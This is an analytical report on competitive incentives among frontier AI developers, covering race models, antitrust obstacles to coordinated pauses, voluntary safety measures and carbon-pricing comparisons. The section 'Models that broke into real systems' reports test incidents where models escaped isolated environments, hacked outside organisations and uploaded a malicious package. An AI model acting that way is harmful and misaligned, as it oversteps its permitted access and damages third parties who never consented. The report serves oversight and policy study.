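*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

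Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

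or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that seldom expects to win has less to lose from making its own victory dangerous.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

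Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while one with a large lead can be careful. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

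Armstrong and colleagues' result about information would count against making developers disclose their progress, but it rests on the strong assumptions that the slightest lead guarantees victory and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both. If luck also affects who wins, cutting precautions improves a developer's chances less, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less fiercely. Emery and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is then often safer than private knowledge, and more dangerous only when small leads settle the race. They also found that the danger grows if the losers' systems can cause a disaster too, partly because each developer relies on the others' care. This version fits the industry better than one in which only the winner can cause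 a disaster, because several frontier developers have powerful models in use at the same time.

### When safety costs performance

How much a developer gains by cutting precautions depends on what safety costs it in performance. Researchers call this cost the safety tax: the extra cost of deploying an AI system that is aligned with human values instead of an equally capable one that is not. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are

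*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*),

where *X*ₛ is the computing power it spends on safety, *p* is the performance of its system, and *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power *β*. The safety tax enters through *θ*. If *θ* is large, a more capable system is much harder to make safe.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both one half and a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 41%. If *θ* is 2, they fall by half. Danger may therefore grow even when a developer spends more on safety. For the same reason, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

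The tax can also be zero or negative if only safe systems sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they often crashed. Competition then encourages safety, but only where customers themselves bear the risk and can see it, as in Tsoy's model.

Jensen and colleagues also asked what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing power than its rivals. A large enough subsidy makes the race safe, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race more dangerous, and often does even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals.

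In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When they divided a fixed pool of resources among more firms, the industry spent more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

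This would explain how an executive can, without contradiction, warn about AI, spend billions on it and ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm removes the pressure on each to cut safety. Asking for such a rule can therefore serve a company's interests, so the request alone is not evidence of concern for the public.

### Whether one firm's restraint slows the others

A firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer approach may still influence its competitors. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors respond by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much this would achieve in an illustrative scenario.

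Three labs in Gan's model choose how much of their computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable, during a period when AI is itself accelerating that research. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. For a rule that binds every lab and maximises their joint payoff, the hurdle is the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. For a lab in a race it is

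*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures this comes to 8.3%. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and the contest for the prize supplies the other 7.5.

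The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. One lab's restraint achieves 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The figures therefore illustrate how the incentives interact and do not predict the outcome of a real race. Competition matters less in the model when the danger is smaller. When the racing risk is 75%, the contest explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, and the harm that labs do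 to one another explains the rest. When the racing risk is 25%, the contest explains only 44%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the two forces. Even the common rule leaves out losses to people outside the labs, so the social optimum would probably require even more caution.

Gan also tested a rule that requires more safety research but does not regulate speed. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power reduces the racing risk from 75% to about 54%. The labs also increase their capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the benefit. A common rule that also regulated speed would reduce the risk to 4%. Audits without speed limits, such as those in the voluntary accord that several companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would leave the incentive to race in place.

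Gan's labs choose one pace and keep to it, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for this with two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. The firms can race at full speed, which equals 1, or pace themselves so that capabilities never overtake safety. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing:

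- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing;
- between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing can last;
- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing can last but unrestrained racing cannot.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the boundaries are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. If the rate of safety progress, *g*, rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

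The three cases resemble those in the two-firm game, except that at low hazards Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, because advances raise both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave society's losses out of the firms' payoffs, so a hazard too low to make the firms slow down could still be far too high for everyone else.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind, what their opponents did, and how the first round went. This gives some support to the idea that rivals respond to one another, but the findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. The experiment also focused on risks to the player who took them, so it provides little evidence about how people treat danger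 to others.

### The race to the top

Amodei argues that careful companies can change what their rivals gain from carelessness. When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it, and when it publishes an analysis of risks, the public can supervise the industry better. In his most detailed example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

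In the two-firm game, this pressure would reduce the 80 that a careless firm takes from a careful one. When *r* is 10% and that figure falls below 55, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. Recruits can also make a firm bear some of the cost of the harm it might do to outsiders. If talented researchers refuse to work for a company that endangers outsiders, hiring becomes more expensive for that company.

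Many of these researchers do appear to care. In July 2026, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported on a statement in which AI workers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. These workers' career choices are supposed to drive the race to the top, yet they asked for the government's help.

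Most of the evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's account of the company he runs, and a rival that becomes interested in a practice may still not adopt it. The mechanism is plausible for precautions that recruits, customers or journalists can see and value, provided that copying them costs a rival less than the staff or sales it would otherwise lose. Published safety techniques fit these conditions well because one company pays for the research and the others get the result cheaply. Written safety policies and published test results are also easy to compare, although a company can copy a policy without funding the work needed to carry it out.

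Outsiders can check a company's classifiers more easily than they can judge how well it protects its model files or how carefully it uses unreleased models internally. But a rival that copies the classifiers takes on a cost that few customers will pay extra to cover. Rivals are least likely to copy a developer that delays a model or refuses to sell a dangerous capability, because they would have to give up the customers they gain from it.

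Competition can raise some precautions while lowering others. For example, companies may compete to publish the most impressive safety research while each shortens the testing period before a release.

Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He also admits a tension in the strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. In the same essay he calls for legislation that would include speed limits and a slower pace of frontier development, which are the precautions that the race to the top is least able to spread.

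### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

In the 10% version of the game, an agreement to take care would raise each firm's payoff from 40.5 to 50. Some people in the industry want such an agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, arguing that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. But once both firms had promised to take care, either could raise its payoff from 50 to 72 by breaking the promise, so an agreement needs a way to detect cheating and respond to it.

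Fudenberg and Koh describe an arrangement in which both firms pace themselves until one sees the other speed up, after which both race forever. It works at intermediate hazards if each firm can see what the other is doing. A company that can hide a new model until release can build up a lead before its rival notices, and the longer the rival takes to notice, the more tempting this becomes. This is a further reason to doubt that secrecy about capabilities makes a race safer. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay.

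Even an agreement that the firms could verify might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. According to Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. A coordinated pause is a hard case. It resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output, because customers would wait longer for better products while the companies avoided the expense of competing. Its main benefit would be a lower risk to the public, which is not obviously a benefit to competition.

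Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective-action problem, because the companies would all earn more if they stopped, but their customers would pay higher prices. Competition law exists partly to prevent companies from agreeing to stop. A court would have to distinguish agreements that protect the public from agreements that protect profits, and an agreement to slow down could do both.

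Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent it. Companies can't easily find out in advance whether a pause would be legal. An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in force, though they once gave some reassurance. Companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Justice for an opinion, but an answer often takes months. An article in ProMarket, a publication about competition, is more critical of cooperation and warns that an industry safety alliance could itself be an illegal cartel.

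Competition law does not rule out all cooperation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect Chinese competitors that copy their models' abilities. This protects each company's own business, so none has to give up an advantage. Shared safety standards are easier to defend under competition law than a pause. Gan notes that the Department of Justice applies the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, and suggests treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. But he does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

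Companies could also slow down without an agreement, each watching what the others do. In *Brooke Group*, a 1993 case about cigarette prices, the US Supreme Court described such unspoken coordination as "not in itself unlawful". Mutual restraint might survive this way at the intermediate hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, the companies would lack the negotiated inspections that would let them trust one another, and any newcomer could disrupt the coordination.

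Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. Firms could then agree to restraint that benefits them jointly, but they would still have no reason to adopt restraint that benefits only outsiders. A legal requirement also avoids the antitrust problem, because companies can obey a statute without making a deal with their rivals. Legislators can set that requirement according to the harm to everyone.

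## What have developers done where no law required it?

In the formal models, a developer with no legal duty still takes some care because it has something to lose, but it favours precautions that attract customers or recruits. Frontier developers' record since 2023 is a rough test of this, because for most of that time no government told them how thoroughly to test a model, how well to guard it or when to release it.

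### What would count as evidence

A company gives evidence of adequate care when it makes a real sacrifice to protect outsiders before a rival, an accident or a legislator pushes it to, and continues as the sacrifice grows. Signs that its care falls short include leaving an easy precaution undone until something goes wrong, withdrawing a promise that has become hard to keep, and preventing outsiders from checking its account of the risks.

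A company's accident record alone is weak evidence of how careful it was. In Shavell's example, the best level of care still left a 10% chance of an accident, and a careless company can go years without one by luck. An accident counts against a company only if the company failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

The test is also imperfect because companies may take precautions to persuade legislators that no new law is necessary. California and the European Union also already require large developers to document how they manage severe risks. With no law and no prospect of one, companies would probably have taken less care.

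Disclosure also distorts the evidence. Much of it concerns Anthropic, partly because the company let outside researchers examine its internal data. A company that refused such access would have a cleaner record without being any safer.

### Frameworks, filters and outside testers

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which states what capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, well before California's law took effect in January 2026. Frameworks cost little and are visible to outsiders, so they are the kind of precaution that should spread when developers compete on safety.

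Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons cost money to run and mainly protect people who are not its customers. They are some of the better evidence that a developer will pay for safety its buyers do not reward.

Some companies also let the government test models before releasing them. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes a May 2026 agreement under which the three companies give early versions to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which may find dangerous capabilities before criminals do. The agreement is voluntary, so the companies can leave it.

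A further step is to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with roughly the access of an employee and check whether its safeguards operate as it claims. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and reported in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also supported independent evaluators with this kind of access. A company that admits an evaluator risks its reputation, because the evaluator may discover something embarrassing. The company also decides whom to admit and can reverse that decision.

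### Anthropic's delay and release pause

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that make up a trained model. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

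Anthropic took three other steps. It moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

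No law required any of this, and the people who stand to gain most are outside the companies. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay's effect.

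The two descriptions are hard to reconcile completely. If continuing research recovers most of the lost time, the delay also sets Anthropic back much less than six weeks against its rivals. But the forecast covers only when capabilities arrive. It leaves out any progress in making Anthropic's weights harder to steal or its next model better aligned, which were the stated reasons for waiting. Six weeks of good security work could be very valuable even if the next model appeared on its original date.

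Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to use its computers for later training stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that the chief executive had announced so publicly. The transfer of staff is easier to interpret, because skilled researchers are scarce and those working on alignment are not making the next model more capable.

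Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days before the announcement, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares rose on the news. Shareholders may have valued the company's reputation for caution, or the shares may have risen for other reasons. Either way, the episode does not show whether Anthropic would accept a delay that its shareholders disliked.

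The release pause protects the public from customers who would misuse a new model. It offers less protection from models that Anthropic doesn't release, because the company can still use them in its own research after 14 days. It also would not have prevented the most alarming incidents of 2026, which happened during testing.

### Models that broke into real systems

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four cases. The company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software.

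Other companies had similar failures. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Meta also disclosed an incident (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), and The Indian Express reported another at Google (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

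These incidents are small examples of a negative externality. The developers alone decided how securely to run the tests, and the models entered the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's cases involved both bad behavior by the models and a faulty connection to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Preventing that behavior may require research that nobody has yet done. But engineers have long known how to isolate a computer from the internet, and doing so costs little compared with training a frontier model.

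Within a few months, models from four developers reached outside systems during tests. A careful company can misconfigure a single test, but bad luck is a less convincing explanation for incidents at four developers. More likely, the industry's testing precautions had not kept pace with what its models could do. Competition may not have caused this shortfall, since developers may simply have underestimated their models.

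The companies deserve some credit for what they did next. Anthropic published an unflattering analysis of its own models, and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, lists an investigation of the Hugging Face incident among its published work. But a company whose model has broken into someone else's system can't count on keeping the break-in quiet, so disclosing it afterwards is weaker evidence of care than a secure test would have been.

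### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR also examined how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. If that process runs too fast, a company may have a much more powerful model before it has worked out how to control the last one. Outsiders cannot see this danger because most of the evidence is available only to the company.

Anthropic writes its own reports on this risk, and METR has reviewed two of them. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report drew on a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also missed the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

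The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered a report from August. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

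METR reached that view after studying internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research and found no bottleneck that would stop it. The estimate may not apply to messier tasks that are harder to grade.

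In both reviews, METR faulted Anthropic for underplaying the acceleration. Two reports are too few to establish a bias, and an honest company can misjudge a new kind of risk. But the reports show why outsiders need to review a developer's assessment of the danger it poses.

Anthropic invited METR to assess the acceleration of its AI R&D, though no law required it to. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic kept control over what the public could learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

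Secrecy here may itself be a precaution, since the public could end up less safe if publication sped up every rival. It also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot separate the two motives. A government inspector could read the full evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for what it knows.

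Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The outside review may have hastened the decision, or the company may have been about to make it anyway.

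The assessment also covered the weeks in which Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down, and his company was accelerating as he wrote. The incentives in a race could explain this without hypocrisy. The acceleration suggests that a sincere wish for restraint, even from the head of a leading developer, had not been enough to produce it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on people inside a company willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI and the researchers give different reasons for the dismissals.

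OpenAI fired three safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

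The public evidence does not settle who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and an employee who mishandles them may deserve to be fired, whatever their motives. But if the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI punished people for giving an evaluator information that the evaluator needed. Even on OpenAI's account, the company itself decided which communications with an outside evaluator were acceptable. Other employees may now be more cautious about what they share, whichever account they believe.

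### Grades and weakened promises

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. Independent experts graded nine companies in six domains, using evidence the institute had collected on 37 indicators. Scores use the American grading scale, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI received failing grades.

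The domains differ more than those totals suggest.

| Domain | Number of indicators | Best grade of any company | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2 |
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 |

Companies did best at publishing information, which is cheap and visible, and worst at preparing for catastrophes that would mostly harm outsiders, as the economic models predict. The low grades for existential safety may also partly reflect a problem that money alone would not solve, since nobody yet knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people.

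The index also grades company practices and does not certify that any particular model is safe, as eWeek points out. A C+ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of dollars or lives, so readers can't use it to work out how far a company falls below the social optimum. The institute is not neutral either, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The ranking of companies is probably more informative than the grades themselves.

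The companies in that ranking compete in the same market under similar pressure, yet their grades ranged from C+ to F, so their leaders evidently have some freedom to be careful. But a strong race to the top should have raised the weakest companies' grades, and three of the nine still failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

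The same article reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Such a commitment requires no sacrifice while the danger is distant, but it becomes harder to keep as models approach that danger, particularly for a company that doubts its rivals will pause too.

Companies can have good reasons to revise an old promise, since a threshold written in 2023 may describe the wrong danger. But if a company drops one because its rivals might not stop, that supports the case for a common rule. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, a few months after the index appeared, does not restore the commitment, because the company chose the timing of the delay and can end it whenever it likes.

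### The White House Accord

The widest set of voluntary promises came from a meeting with the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Later White House statements list Musk's company SpaceX instead of xAI.

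Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
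- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. The industry adopted this common commitment only after several companies had such incidents during the summer.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after another meeting, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

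A company can meet all of these deadlines and still be unsafe. It can hire an auditor by the end of December, but Stan observes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves and hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

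Voluntary deadlines still have some value. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists and rivals can point that out, and the embarrassment may be worse for the company than complying. The accord also covers xAI, which failed the safety index. DeepSeek and Mistral failed too, but they did not sign.

The accord is ambiguous evidence of what firms do without being forced. Its signatories may have wanted better controls all along and welcomed the chance to adopt them together, or they may have preferred a two-page promise to a statute. In either case, six competitors committed to outside audits at the same time, at the government's invitation, although any of them could have done so years earlier.

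### How far companies go alone

Developers have been quickest to adopt precautions they can publish and keep under their own control, such as safety frameworks, risk reports and tests by evaluators they choose. Some have also paid for misuse filters, and Anthropic has accepted a modest delay. Developers have been slower to keep their tests from harming third parties, and several have retreated from promises to stop. None of the arrangements described so far lets an outsider block a release or publish evidence over a company's objection.

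Anthropic's waiting period is an unusually direct example of a developer doing less alone than it thinks every developer should do. In the essay that announced the 14-day wait, Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

Lifland estimates the effect of each wait if it were kept up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are highly uncertain, and Lifland would prefer an even longer wait.

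Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, so Anthropic may lengthen it once it learns to work around the interruption. Competition is a simpler explanation for the difference, since a developer that waits 90 days alone could lose most of a lead that lasts only a few months. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has echoed the call for guardrails.

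## What does the comparison with climate policy show, and where does it fail?

People who want the law to require more of AI developers often point to climate change. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, gives the simplest form of the analogy. Carbon dioxide emissions harm the whole world, and the company responsible bears only part of that harm, so it has too little reason to cut its emissions. AI developers may be in the same position, because society as a whole would suffer many of the harms from their systems. The paper words this cautiously and does not state government policy.

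*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, starts from the benefit of safety instead of the harm from AI. It treats safe AI, like a stable climate, as a public good that each country is tempted to let others provide.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after California's governor asked for advice on regulating AI, examines how earlier industries handled evidence of danger. It uses the climate comparison to show that the oil industry had such evidence and played it down in public. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute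 published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should draw on companies' expertise but have independent parties check their claims. They do not suggest that AI companies share the oil companies' motives, and they take no position on any particular bill.

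The need for independent checks is probably greater for AI than for climate change, because outside researchers cannot study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving only because Anthropic gave it access. University scientists could study the atmosphere without ExxonMobil's permission, and their findings matched the company's.

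### What carbon prices have achieved

Governments price carbon in two ways. A carbon tax charges a set amount for each tonne emitted. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit and lets companies trade them. In both cases, an emitter that can avoid a tonne for less than the price has a reason to do so.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon pricing schemes. The evaluations compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. On average, introducing a price reduced emissions by 10.4%, with estimates of 7.3% for the European Union's trading scheme and 5.4% for British Columbia's carbon tax. Studies that find a clear effect are more likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered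 the overall average to 6.8%. The reviewers found no evaluation for 18 of the 38 schemes in place by 2015.

Advocates sometimes cite a much larger number. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), writes that emissions covered by the European scheme have fallen by roughly 47%. That is the total fall since the scheme began in 2005, including any reductions due to cheaper renewable energy and other policies. The 7.3% estimate isolates the effect of introducing the price, but it mainly reflects the early years and may miss later reductions from a tighter cap. The scheme's effect today could therefore be well above 7% but still far below 47%.

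Carbon pricing has worked even though governments have set most prices very low. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 policies now cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, including those with no price, that is about $6 a tonne.

Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, compare carbon prices with the damage done by a tonne of emissions. Estimates of that damage vary widely, but the median of about 11,500 estimates in one database is $103. Most carbon markets charge less than $10, which adds about 2% to the price of petrol. A price of $100 would add about 15%. Less than 0.5% of the world's emissions are priced that high.

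Even low prices on carbon can be hard to keep. Australia repealed its carbon tax after two years. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon tax revenue fell 20% in 2025, largely because Canada abolished its federal charge on fuel.

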